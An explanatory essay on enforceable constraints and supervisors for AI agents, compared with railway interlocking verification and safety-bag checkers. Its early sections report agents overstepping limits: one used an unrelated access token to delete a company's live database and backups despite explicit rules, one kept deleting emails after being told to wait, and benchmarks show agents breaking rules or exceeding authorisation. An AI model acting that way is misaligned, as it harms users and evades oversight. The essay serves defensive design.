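# Writing enforceable constraints for AI agents with open-ended actions

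## What makes a constraint on an AI agent enforceable?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, seeing their results and choosing again. Its actions are requests to other software, such as reading a mailbox, paying an invoice or running a program. A constraint on an agent is a written condition that every allowed action, or sequence of actions, must satisfy. A specification is the full set of these conditions in a form a machine can check. An agent can still violate a written constraint, so enforcing it requires a supervisor, a component outside the agent that sees each proposed action and can allow, change or block it.

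Engineers built supervisors for railway signals and shared computers long before language models existed. Agents are harder to supervise because an agent that can write free text and programs can act in ways nobody listed beforehand, whereas a signal box has a fixed number of levers. Some constraints on such an agent will hold whatever the model does, while others only appear to.

### The agent loop

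For example, an office agent might work for one person and have six tools, each a named function. A tool call is the agent's request to run one of them with given arguments.

| Tool call | Effect | What the agent fills in |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox() | Returns the user's messages, including text that strangers wrote | Nothing |
| get_transactions() | Returns the account history | Nothing |
| send_money(payee, amount) | Orders a bank transfer | A name and a number |
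| send_email(recipient, body) | Sends a message that nobody can recall | An address and any text |
| delete_file(path) | Removes a file | A location |
| run_shell(command) | Runs a command on the user's computer | Any program |

The user has one standing rule: no payment unless the user approved that payee and amount.

Suppose the user now asks the agent to deal with the caterer's invoice. The model receives the request with descriptions of the tools, and produces a short piece of structured text that names read_inbox. This text has no effect until ordinary software around the model, which developers call the harness, parses it and runs the function. The harness then adds the messages the function returns to the model's input. The model might then produce another call, such as send_money("Marlow Catering", 480). The harness runs that too and returns the bank's confirmation to the model. The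 loop continues until the model writes a final answer instead of a call.

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules about agents and formalizes the agent's loop. Given the user's instruction u and the current state s_i, the model picks an action a_i = Δ(u, s_i). The action returns an observation, which the agent uses to form the next state, s_(i+1). The states and actions up to step i make up the trace τ_i. To enforce a rule, the supervisor evaluates a function E(τ_i, a_i) on the trace and the proposed action, and lets the action run only if the result is "safe". The supervisor does this before the action runs, because once the bank has accepted the order, a check can only report what went wrong.

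The gap is easy to use for send_money, since the call has two arguments and a rule can refer to both. It is harder to write a rule for the body of an email, because it can hold a greeting, a bank password or a promise to pay. With run_shell, the agent's six tools no longer correspond to six kinds of action. The agent can delete a file with delete_file, with a shell command, or with a script that it writes and runs later. If it finds a key to the bank's programming interface on the disk, it can also pay someone without send_money by sending the request itself. The agent therefore has an open-ended action space, a set of possible actions too varied to list.

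### Instructions that nothing enforces

The easiest way to impose the payment rule is to type it into the prompt. A case from April 2026 illustrates how much protection that gives. On April 24, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the system when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which required an access token, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it carried authority over everything the company kept with its hosting provider, Railway. A single call named volumeDelete removed the database and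 the backups stored beside it in nine seconds.

The agent had been running under explicit safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted one of them, "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", and admitted to breaking it. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did because, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, a model generates such explanations from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. The quoted rule is more informative. It covers only git, a tool for managing versions of code, and volumeDelete is not a git command, so a supervisor that enforced the rule literally would have allowed the deletion.

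No supervisor blocked the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab writes that the request carried a valid token and the API executed it, as it would have for any script. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that people could undo them, but the API the agent used did not. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to that API. Crane described system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing". The delay is a different kind of constraint because it applies to every caller, including one that was never given a rule.

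An advisory constraint is text that the model reads and that makes some actions less likely. An enforced constraint is a check that software outside the model applies to each action and that can block it. In the documentation for its Agent Control Specification, a format for attaching such checks to agents, Microsoft says that prompts are useful but unenforceable, because the instructions sit in the same stream of text as the user's messages, retrieved documents, tool results and anything an attacker has planted there.

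Advice can constrain an agent, but how well it works depends heavily on the model and on where the rule appears. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in 97 office scenarios where an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. When the harness pressed the agents to keep going until the task was done, they broke rules in 8.5% of runs if the user had stated them, and in 43.6% if the same rules were in an internal document. For rules in documents, the rate ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models. Ignorance explains almost none of these violations. In 98.3% of the document cases, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool, and in 87 of the 98 cases examined by a judging model, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

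Evidence from banking is more encouraging. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents on rules of conduct for banks and found that they almost never broke rules about the order of steps, such as checking identity before disclosing anything. Across all the rules, though, two of the set-ups still produced violations in 9.6% and 11.5% of episodes. More reasoning doesn't seem to help much. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents that were technically free to exceed what a user had authorised did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with hardly any difference between low and high reasoning effort.

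These rates come from situations designed to tempt agents into breaking a rule, so they overstate how often agents do so in ordinary work. But even a low rate adds up over many conflicts. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking the rule in each conflict, and the conflicts are independent, it has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once in a hundred conflicts.

An agent can also lose an instruction partway through a task. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until told. It began deleting emails anyway. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue said the instruction was lost during compaction, when a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary to save space. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent never deleted anything without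 approval in 100 sessions before compaction, but it did in 30 of 100 afterwards. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced that to 13. Prohibitions seem especially likely to be lost. On real coding sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

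Putting the check outside the model makes a rule more enforceable, at least when software can decide whether the rule has been broken. *SOCpilot* (2026) gave models from several providers the same written policy for responding to security incidents. Their proposals broke it at quite different rates, and a fixed program that checked the proposals afterwards brought all the rates close to zero. Every violation in that test was a missing approval, which is about as easy to check for as a violation can be. The office agent's payment rule also requires an approval.

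### The reference monitor and the four conditions

An outside supervisor can enforce a constraint only if it sees the agent's action, can decide in time whether the action breaks the constraint, and can stop it. The agent must also have no way to bypass the supervisor.

These conditions come from a problem the US Air Force had around 1970. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them could write programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, James Anderson (1972) reported an expert panel's proposal for a "reference monitor", which would check every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user was allowed to do. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The panel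 required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

"Always invoked" means that every action must be observable to the supervisor and that none can take effect without passing through it. Security engineers came to call this complete mediation. The panel showed how a Honeywell machine of the time failed this requirement. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test completely.

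PocketOS follows the same pattern. Railway's dashboard had safeguards, but the agent used an older interface that lacked them. Even a perfect check on the office agent's send_money tool does little good if the agent can reach the bank directly through run_shell. The Air Force panel thought the machines of its time could support a secure system if users could only submit queries, but not if they could program. An office agent without run_shell resembles the query system. If the agent has run_shell, the supervisor has to watch at a lower level, where programs interact with the operating system. *AgentBouncer* (2026) does this by intercepting system calls, the requests a running program makes for files and network connections, because one tool call can conceal many of them.

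The supervisor needs the same protection. *Agenra* (2026) checks tool calls with a core whose functions have mathematical proofs, but it still has to assume that nobody can modify the monitor or the path from it to the tools. That assumption is doubtful if the agent has a shell on the machine where its supervisor runs.

A constraint can stop an action only if it operates somewhere between the model's decision and the action's execution. Yue's several messages telling the agent to stop had no effect. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the deletions ended only when Yue killed the processes on the computer. Killing the processes did not depend on how the model responded, whereas the messages were only more text for it to read.

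Deciding in time is often the hardest condition to meet with agents. It was hardly a problem for the Air Force panel, because looking up a cell in a table always gives an answer. If the user approves a payment by pressing a button that writes a payee and an amount into a record the agent cannot edit, the supervisor only has to compare two fields. If the approval exists only as a remark in the conversation ("fine, go ahead with the caterer"), the supervisor has to interpret language, and this remark does not mention an amount. Designers can hand such questions to a second language model, as *AgentBouncer* does for requests that its fixed rules do not cover. But no one can test a language model completely, so this approach does not meet the panel's third requirement. In the banking tests, a reviewer built on the same model as the agent usefully reduced violations, from 9.6% to 6.4% of episodes,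 but did not prevent them all.

### Forbidden lists, allowed lists and two kinds of error

A specification can list forbidden actions and allow everything else, or list allowed actions and block everything else. The git rule at PocketOS was an entry on a list of forbidden actions, and it failed as such lists usually do, because its writers had not thought of the harmful action. The payment rule works as a list of allowed actions, because it blocks any transfer not in the record of approvals.

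Mistakes in an allowed list are also noticed sooner than mistakes in a forbidden list. A user whose legitimate payee is missing from an allowed list will complain within the day, but probably nobody will notice that a dangerous command is missing from a forbidden list until an agent runs it. Security engineers have preferred allowed lists for this reason since the 1970s. For the same reason, it is better for a supervisor to refuse an action when its own check crashes.

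An allowed list takes away little of send_money's usefulness, but it may take away most of run_shell's, since nobody can write down in advance every program an office agent might legitimately need. Microsoft's worked example, a rule that stops an email agent from writing to anyone outside the organisation, falls somewhere between the two. The rule is easy to check and prevents a whole class of leaks, but it would also stop an office agent from replying to the caterer.

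A supervisor can make two errors. It can miss a harmful action, or it can stop a legitimate one, which is called a false block. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that can only answer "yes" or "no" must lean towards one answer, because whether an action is authorised often depends on the user's intent, which no one can fully specify beforehand. Precision reflects how often a monitor makes false blocks, and recall reflects how often it misses harmful actions. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write AgentSpec rules for household robots, the rules reached 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, so about 4 in 100 of the actions they flagged were harmless, and they missed about 29 in 100 of the hazardous ones.

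Which error is more common seems to depend on who is judging. Of the failures that users described in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 4.2% involved agents taking consequential steps without asking, and 1.2% involved agents asking needlessly. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a test that found the opposite pattern when models reviewed proposed actions. The models held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work pass.

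If supervisors were judged only on the harms they miss, the best one would be one that refuses every call. It would satisfy the payment rule perfectly, because the rule is a safety property (a requirement that something bad never happens), but the caterer would never get paid. We therefore also need to measure permissiveness, which is how much legitimate behaviour a set of constraints allows.

A supervisor can apply its rules correctly and still allow a harmful action. *Agenra* gives the example of a compromised directory that returns the wrong address. The monitor applies its lookup rule correctly, but the message goes to the wrong person. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an outside monitor allowed no deletions outside the agent's permitted scope in 1,350 trials, but in 31 of 42 trials of another kind, the agent deleted files within that scope, which the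 monitor had no grounds to prevent. Similarly, if a fraudster sends the office agent a convincing invoice and the user approves the payee and the amount, the supervisor correctly allows the payment because it follows the rule.

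## How do railway interlockings rule out unsafe states, and where have they failed?

A railway interlocking checks each request for a path through a junction, whether from a signaller or, as is now often the case, a computer. It lets the signal turn green only if the track meets a set of written conditions. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) dates the first mechanical interlockings to 1843. Engineers have therefore had a long time to learn what those conditions must cover, partly from accidents that the conditions failed to prevent.

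### Points, signals and routes

Trains cannot steer, so they change tracks at points (switches, in North America), where movable steel blades guide the wheels onto one track or another. Points have a "normal" position, usually the straight one, and a "reverse" position. If the blades move under a train, they can derail it. Trains also generally need more distance to stop than the driver can see, as Pachl (2021) explains in *Railway Signalling Principles*, so drivers depend on signals beside the line. A green signal authorises a train to enter the track beyond it, and a red one forbids it.

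The interlocking also needs data on where the trains are. Engineers divide the line into track sections and run an electric current through the rails of each. The current holds up a relay, a switch worked by an electromagnet. When a train enters the section, its axles connect the two rails and divert the current from the relay, which drops and marks the section as occupied. A broken wire or any other interruption of the current also drops the relay, so an empty section looks occupied and trains wait unnecessarily but do not collide. Engineers call equipment with this bias fail-safe.

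A route is a path for one train, usually from one signal to the next. According to Pachl, a safe route must meet five conditions before the signal at its start can turn green. The interlocking must have set and locked all the points, and it must keep them locked for as long as the train may run over them. It must lock out conflicting movements. The route must have protection against vehicles running in from a converging track, and every section the train may enter must be clear. Locking the points requires both logic that ignores commands to move them and a metal catch that holds their blades.

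In a mechanical signal box, the signaller pulled levers that moved the points and signals through wires and rods. Engineers connected the levers so that setting one route physically blocked the levers for any conflicting route. The mechanism never moved anything by itself. Relay interlockings, which appeared in 1929, replaced the connections between levers with electric circuits, and computer-based interlockings, from 1978, replaced the circuits with software. The main computer-based type on Britain's main lines is Solid State Interlocking (SSI), which British Rail and two suppliers developed in the 1980s. It repeatedly reads the state of the track, computes a response, and sends commands to the points and signals.

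### A junction with 256 states

In a simple example, a single track from A divides at points P into lines to B and C. A connects to B when P is normal and to C when P is reverse. The four track sections are TA, TB and TC on the three arms and TP over the points. Signals SA, SB and SC control trains approaching the points from each arm. P has two positions, each section is clear or occupied, and each signal is red or green, so the junction has 2 × 16 × 8 = 256 states.

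A state is acceptable if it meets four rules. At most one signal may be green. SA may be green only if TP and the section ahead (TB or TC, depending on P) are both clear. SB may be green only if P is normal and both TP and TA are clear. SC may be green only if P is reverse and both TP and TA are clear.

| Green signal | Movement | Position of P | Sections that must be clear | Allowed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
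| None | None | Either | None | 32 |
| SA | A to B | Normal | TP, TB | 4 |
| SA | A to C | Reverse | TP, TC | 4 |
| SB | B to A | Normal | TP, TA | 4 |
| SC | C to A | Reverse | TP, TA | 4 |

In each row with a green signal, two sections can still be either clear or occupied, which gives four states. The rules allow 48 states in total and forbid the other 208.

The limit of one green signal excludes only four states that the other rules would permit. In these, SA is green together with SB or SC while all the sections they need are empty. No train is in danger yet, but two trains could then set off towards each other over the points. The other rules already prevent SB and SC from being green together, because they need P in different positions. Pachl notes that in real interlockings, likewise, routes that need the same points in opposite positions exclude each other automatically, while opposing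 routes over the same track need a special rule.

A fifth rule, which governs changes between states, allows P to move only when TP is clear and all signals are red. Suppose a train is standing on TP with every signal red. The list of 48 allowed states includes this situation both with P normal and with P reverse, but moving P from one position to the other would shift the track under the train. A list of allowed states cannot rule out this movement, because the movement starts and ends in allowed states.

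A train could still derail under all five rules. Suppose SA is green, a train is approaching it at speed, and the signaller turns SA back to red. All signals are now red and TP is clear, so the fifth rule lets P move. The driver cannot stop in time and reaches the blades while they are moving. Railways prevent this with approach locking. Once a train is so near that the signal would change in front of the driver, the interlocking keeps the route locked even after the signal returns to red. Railways that follow German practice lock the route as soon as the signal turns green, whether or not a train is near.

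Railways supervise their signallers well without listing every unsafe state. The 208 forbidden states of this junction would fit on a few sheets of paper, but a real interlocking has far too many states to list or sort into safe and unsafe ones. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, put the number of potentially reachable states at about 2^2000, a number with more than 600 digits. Engineers instead list the rules and the ways in which the state can change, which makes a much shorter list.

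### Proving a rule without visiting the states

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted change of state preserves. If engineers can prove both parts, then by mathematical induction the condition holds in every state the system reaches. The length of the argument does not depend on the number of states.

The rule for SB is that whenever SB is green, P is normal and TP and TA are clear. The rule holds at the start because all signals are red. The program carries out the command to move P to reverse only if TP is clear and all signals are red. If the rule held before the command, it still holds afterwards, because SB was red and stays red. This argument doesn't depend on whether there are trains on TA, TB or TC, so it covers all eight combinations at once.

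Suppose instead that a programmer forgot to test for red signals. A state with SB green, P normal and both sections clear satisfies the rule, but the command then moves P, leaving SB green with P reverse. The proof fails on a specific state that an engineer can inspect.

Iliasov and colleagues write each of these checks as H ⊢ G. The hypotheses H are that the invariant holds in the previous state and that a certain update happens. The goal G is that the invariant holds in the new state. Both signallers and trains cause updates. When a train passes SA and enters TP, the program has to turn SA red in the same cycle, and the proof can treat both events as one update.

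The small junction has 16 kinds of update. Each signal can turn green or red, P can move either way, and each section can become occupied or clear. Checking each of the four rules on states (the invariants) against each update takes 64 checks, which is not much of a saving over checking 256 states. But if engineers add ten track sections, the number of states rises to 262,144, while the number of updates rises only to 36. A real interlocking has about 50 invariants and typically around 10,000 updates, so it needs about half a million checks, which a computer can do in minutes.

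Most early automatic verification used model checkers. A model checker takes a finite model of a system and searches the states it can reach for one that breaks a given rule. Researchers began applying these tools to interlockings in the 1990s, but only to small networks or parts of networks. The number of states grows exponentially with the size of the layout, a problem called state explosion. Ter Beek and colleagues cite a systematic study of two widely used model checkers, SPIN and NuSMV, which found that they could verify interlockings only for small railway networks.

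Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the number of states a tool must check. A rule about one set of points usually depends on only a small part of the layout, so a tool can leave out the rest. Haxthausen, Fantechi and Gori, in *Decomposing the Verification of Interlocking Systems*, divide a large network into smaller ones. James, Moller and colleagues (2014), in *On Modelling and Verifying Railway Interlockings*, proved that if their model allows a safety violation with any number of trains of any length, it also allows one with only two trains, so checking two is enough. Commercial tools now often combine model checking with induction, which also avoids exploring the whole state space.

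Induction can also produce false errors, because it covers every state that satisfies the invariant, including states that can never occur. For example, engineers divide a route into sub-routes, which the interlocking locks all at once and frees one after another behind the train. If the last sub-route is free, the others must be free too, so many SSI programs test only the last one, a habit from when processing power was scarce. A prover that checks a single update without information about this order will also consider a state in which the last sub-route is free and an earlier one is still locked, and report an error. The remedy is to prove the order of release as a separate invariant and then add it to the hypotheses.

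### What SafeCap found in real interlockings

SafeCap, the tool that Iliasov and colleagues built with signalling engineers, applies this method to SSI. It takes the track plan and the control program, which engineers already produce for each site. The SSI language has no loops or recursion, so a program translates into a fixed list of updates. *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* (Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 174 routes. The part of its program that handles route requests became 7,774 updates, equivalent to one endless loop around 7,774 if-then statements. No person could usefully read them all, but their simple structure suits a prover.

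Writing the invariants is the harder part. A signalling engineer first states a principle in ordinary English, then rewrites it in a restricted form with a fixed template. One example is, roughly, "for every set of points commanded to a new position, the track sections over the points are clear." This form removes ambiguities but is still readable to the signalling engineer. A specialist then translates it into logic by hand. The logical version can compare the new state with the previous one, which lets SafeCap handle rules about changes, such as the fifth rule of the small junction.

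The checks are fast. For one project with 140 routes and 48 sets of points, SafeCap checked 55 invariants against 11,078 updates in 37 seconds. Another project had 190 routes and almost the same number of signals, but its program produced 112,560 updates and took 265 seconds. Checking time depends more on branching in the program than on the size of the station. The prover fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 provable checks, so half a million checks should leave fewer than 50 false alarms of this kind for people to sort out.

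In its first trials, on five layouts, SafeCap found all 14 known errors. Two were real mistakes that other checks had already caught, and the developers had planted the other twelve. This is evidence that the tool works on the kinds of error its developers had in mind, but little evidence that it finds errors they had not thought of. By 2022, SafeCap had verified 26 British interlockings, six as trials and 20 for live signalling projects.

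Iliasov and colleagues sort the violations the tool reported into four categories. One category is errors that needed correcting. Another is vulnerabilities, where the program was safe only because of a distant part of the logic. In one case from the trials, an interlocking set and cancelled routes at its neighbour's request without doing any checks of its own. This was safe as long as the neighbour had already done the checks, but an engineer who later changed the neighbour's program might not know that the first interlocking depended on them.

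The third category was intentional violations, where engineers had left out a principle at a particular place for operational reasons, such as letting one train couple to the front of another. The fourth was false positives. The paper gives no figures for the four categories, so it does not show how many dangerous errors human checkers had missed.

In *Rule-Directed Safety Validation of SSI-Based Interlocking Application Data Models*, Minkowitz reports that SSI-based interlockings had failed on site and put the railway into unsafe states. The root cause of every reported incident was a wrong or incomplete condition for letting points move, equivalent to leaving TP out of the fifth rule. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, responded by requiring suppliers to check for these errors automatically. Minkowitz's employer, Alstom, built a tool that searches for execution paths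 leading to a forbidden state. It takes a few minutes to check all the points in an area of medium complexity, but several days to check a single set of points where trains can cross between interlockings.

Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues report in *The SafeCap trajectory* (2023) that SafeCap has been formally approved for use on the British railway and used in a large number of commercial projects. In *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (2025), Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues address how to define exactly what a proof covers. SafeCap's proofs cover only part of what engineers must check in an interlocking's program, and the program is only part of the signalling system. If nobody records the limits of a proof, engineers may check some things twice and others not at all.

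### Why the rules do not include "no collisions"

SafeCap verifies 55 signalling principles, none of which is that trains must not collide. Iliasov and colleagues call it "almost hopeless" to verify the absence of collisions in the strictest sense, because an interlocking controls only the signals and points, while the driver controls the brakes. A signal conveys little information and only over a short distance, trains differ in how well they brake, and drivers occasionally misjudge and pass a red signal. Staff also have to couple some trains together, and other trains share a platform, so a literal ban on two trains in the same section would block both operations.

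The principles are conditions on what the interlocking can read and command. One requires an overlap, a stretch of track beyond a red signal where a train can still stop safely if the driver brakes too late. The overlap keeps a moderate mistake from causing a collision, though it does not make the driver brake on time. Experts derived such principles from the basic aims of preventing collisions and derailments, and wrote them into standards.

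Other researchers do prove the absence of collisions, but only by including trains and drivers in the model. James and colleagues check directly that no two trains occupy the same track, that no train runs through wrongly set points, and that no points move under a train. They assume that drivers who pass a red signal stop within the overlap, and that the track equipment reacts instantly and never breaks. According to ter Beek and colleagues, engineers who verified the control system of New York's Flushing Line also proved collision avoidance for the system as a whole. In the process, the engineers uncovered critical assumptions about the system's parts, which they could then communicate to the people responsible for those parts.

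Both approaches therefore rest on assumptions about brakes, drivers and equipment. James and colleagues write these into the model, while SafeCap leaves them to the people who write the standards. Leaving them out makes each SafeCap rule enforceable, because software can test every term in it, but conforming to the 55 principles does not guarantee the absence of collisions. If the standards had no approach locking, an interlocking program could pass every check and still let points move in front of a train. No proof can replace the evidence that the principles are complete, which comes from expert review and from what Iliasov and colleagues describe as more than two centuries of railway history.

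### Clapham Junction and Waterloo

A proof about an interlocking's program also assumes that the program receives correct information. Among other conditions for using their results, SafeCap's developers require engineers to install the trackside equipment according to the plans and wire the inputs and outputs to match the program. Two accidents on the lines into London's Waterloo station happened because the wiring did not match.

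On December 12, 1988, a signal near Clapham Junction let a passenger train run into the back of another at high speed. The collision killed 35 people and injured 484, as the chief inspector of Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) recalled in 2018 when publishing *Report 19/2018* on a later accident. The signaller had made no mistake. According to the minister's summary of the public inquiry in Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament, technicians did faulty wiring work on November 27 while modernising the signalling, and nobody carried out the routine checks that would have found it. On December 11, during further work, someone accidentally moved a wire that should have been removed two weeks earlier. The wire made an electrical connection that sent false messages to the signal.

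The loose wire defeated the fail-safe design of the track circuit. That design protects against a loss of current, because the relay then drops and the section appears occupied. According to RailTarget, a trade publication, the wire touched the terminal of a relay that repeated the state of a track section. It supplied current where there should have been none, so an occupied section appeared clear. In the small junction, this would be like TP reading as clear with a train on it. The rule for SA would then allow a green signal, and every check of the logic would still succeed. A monitor that relies on a compromised directory fails in the same way.

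*Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) dealt largely with how people organised the work, and found major defects in how British Rail's signalling department had managed it. Its recommendations included making a single project manager responsible for an entire signalling project, from the first estimate to completion.

In the later accident, on August 15, 2017, a passenger train leaving Waterloo hit a stationary engineering train at 13 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt. RAIB found that a set of points had diverted the train from its intended route, and that the points were in the wrong position because of uncontrolled wiring added during signalling tests.

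The wire was there to make a test work. Engineers were using a test desk to send the interlocking simulated reports of the points' position. Modern Railways' *A temporary wire left in place was the cause* explains that they had to move a lineside equipment cabinet, and that the new wiring gave one of the two relays that detect these points its own circuit. This was safe in itself, because the interlocking still needed both relays before it would set a route. But the test desk could no longer operate the relay with the new circuit, so over the weekend before the accident someone added a temporary wire in the relay room, and it was left in place.

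RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* describes images from the train's camera that show a green signal with the points in an intermediate position, neither normal nor reverse. The 256-state junction has no such state because it gives P only two positions. Real blades can stop anywhere between them, so a real interlocking distinguishes between commanding points to move and detecting that they have arrived. At Waterloo, the added wire made the detection false. The interlocking drawings also left out temporary wires belonging to the test desk, so the people making the change were working from an incomplete description of the system.

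RAIB's report devotes a section to the parallels with Clapham. In both cases, people working on the signalling altered the information that the interlocking received, and trains then ran on the altered system. SafeCap would not have caught either fault, because neither was in the program.

### When the checker also sets the route

The accidents also show a change in what interlockings do. Taylor and colleagues point out that in a mechanical signal box, a person set the route and a separate mechanism checked it. A lever would not move if the signaller made a mistake, and a fault in the mechanism was dangerous only if the signaller also chose a dangerous route.

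In a relay or computer-based interlocking, the signaller only requests a route, by pressing a couple of buttons. The interlocking then moves the points and clears the signals. Because the same system sets and checks the route, a single fault can start a dangerous movement as well as fail to prevent one.

Further automation has removed more of the people who might notice an error. A control system can now request a route, perhaps on instructions from another system that manages traffic, and on some lines a computer drives the train. The interlocking still checks the requests it receives from the control system, but no one independently checks the commands it sends to the track. By contrast, the Elektra interlocking has a separately written rule checker.

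Taylor and colleagues give an example of how the mixture causes trouble inside a program. Suppose an engineer wants to set some points on a neighbouring track so that a stray vehicle cannot run into a protected route. If the engineer mistypes the name of those points, this added protection may itself create a hazard by moving a different set of points under a train. Taylor and colleagues suggest dividing the program into small modules that can each do very little. Where an extra control adds little safety, they suggest that engineers may do better to put it in a separate, less critical device than to risk errors in the core of the interlocking.

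### What makes a railway specifiable

A large station has too many possible states to list, just as an agent has too many possible actions. The number of possibilities therefore cannot be what makes agents harder to constrain than railways, which have other advantages.

Every rule of the small junction is written in terms of points, signals and track sections, each with a small set of values. Engineers have kept this vocabulary while the technology changed from levers to software. A new station has a different layout but the same kinds of object, so the same principles apply. The two arguments of the office agent's send_money tool come close to such a limited vocabulary, but the free text of an email does not.

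Trains also run on rails and can turn off only at points, so an interlocking can govern where a train goes by controlling a few of them. Its designers can therefore write a complete list of updates, which the inductive proof needs. Part of the office agent's payment rule could be an invariant in the same sense: every transfer so far matches an approval by the user. This holds at the start, when there are no transfers, and only a new transfer can break it. If send_money is the only way to pay, a supervisor that checks each call preserves the invariant. If the agent also has run_shell, the list of updates includes one that can do almost anything, and the proof no longer works.

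Complete mediation takes deliberate work even on a railway. Some sidings have points that staff move by hand, which the interlocking cannot command. Pachl describes a lock for these points that releases its key only when they are in the proper position. The key normally sits in an electric device that the interlocking controls. While a route is set over the points, the device holds the key, so nobody can unlock them. Detection also has gaps. Rusty or dirty rails can stop a track circuit from registering a train, so most railways require a minimum number of trains over each section, typically one a day. Some maintenance vehicles do not register reliably, so staff have to protect them by keeping signals at red.

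A railway also has a safe state, with all signals red. In the small junction, this state satisfies the four rules on states wherever the trains are and however the points are set, so 32 of the 48 allowed states have all signals red. All four rules restrict green signals and none requires one, so turning a signal red can never break them. An interlocking can therefore stop traffic when something is uncertain or a wire breaks, and staff have written procedures to follow for moving trains while it is out of order. A train takes time to stop after a signal turns red, so the interlocking has to keep the points locked for a while after the change. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for an agent that has paid a deposit but not yet confirmed the booking.

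Finally, the rules change slowly enough for people to write them down and test them against experience. Iliasov and colleagues found that standards differ between railways and evolve, so in 2025 they proposed naming each set of properties to track which one a proof had used. But a principle such as locking points under a train outlasts any particular interlocking, and engineers can spend years refining how to state it. An office agent, by contrast, can gain a new tool in an afternoon, and someone then has to recheck every rule that relied on the old list of tools.

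## What happened when independent rule checkers supervised untrusted controllers?

A modern railway interlocking both sets a train's route and checks that it is safe. In the 1980s, engineers in Austria separated the two jobs again by giving an independently written program a veto over the program that set the routes. Researchers later designed similar checkers for traffic lights, a brain-surgery device, a nuclear reactor and several robots, and the US Air Force put one in its fighter aircraft. In each case, nobody could fully verify the controller, as is also true of a language model.

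### Elektra's two channels

Alcatel Austria, the country's main supplier of railway signalling, began developing the Elektra interlocking in 1985 and put the first one into operation in 1989. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes separate defences against hardware failures and design mistakes. Elektra runs three computers in parallel, so it can continue when one fails and bring that one back without stopping. Three copies of the same program contain the same mistakes, so Elektra also has two channels with different software.

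The logic channel does the work of an ordinary interlocking, except that it only proposes commands to the points and signals. The safety channel checks each proposal against its own rules, and a command reaches the track only if the safety channel commits it.

Suppose a train is standing on TP, the section over the points in the small junction, and a programming error makes the logic channel command the points to move. The safety channel blocks the command because it has a rule that points may not move while the section over them is occupied. It can apply this rule without any information about which route the signaller wanted or what the correct command would have been.

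The channels also use different styles of programming. The logic channel's program is procedural, a series of steps for setting a route. The safety channel's program is written in PAMELA, a rule language for real-time control. Each rule pairs a condition with a conclusion, and the software that runs the language looks for rules whose conditions match the current facts. Two programmers are less likely to make the same mistake when one writes steps and the other writes prohibitions. A signalling engineer can also read each prohibition more or less by itself and compare it with the regulation it came from, without tracing the whole program.

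The idea came from artificial intelligence, which in the 1980s often meant "expert systems" built from such rules. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a prototype of the safety module in an earlier rule language, OPS83, with about 100 to 200 rules, few enough for one person to read. Elektra's AI was the simple, readable checker, unlike the AI in an office agent, which is the part that needs checking.

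By 1995, about 15 Elektra interlockings were in operation. This is decent evidence that a railway can operate daily with a checker that can veto commands, because staff would hardly have tolerated one that kept refusing correct routes. It is much weaker evidence that the checker prevented accidents. To judge that, we would need to know how many dangerous commands the safety channel stopped.

### Safe, not necessarily correct

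Engineers call a checker of this kind a safety bag. The term is defined in part 7 of IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009). A safety bag is an external monitor, on an independent computer and built to a different specification, that is meant only to ensure the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". It watches the main computer continuously and prevents the system from entering an unsafe state. If the main computer is heading towards a hazard, either the safety bag or the main computer must bring the system back to a safe state.

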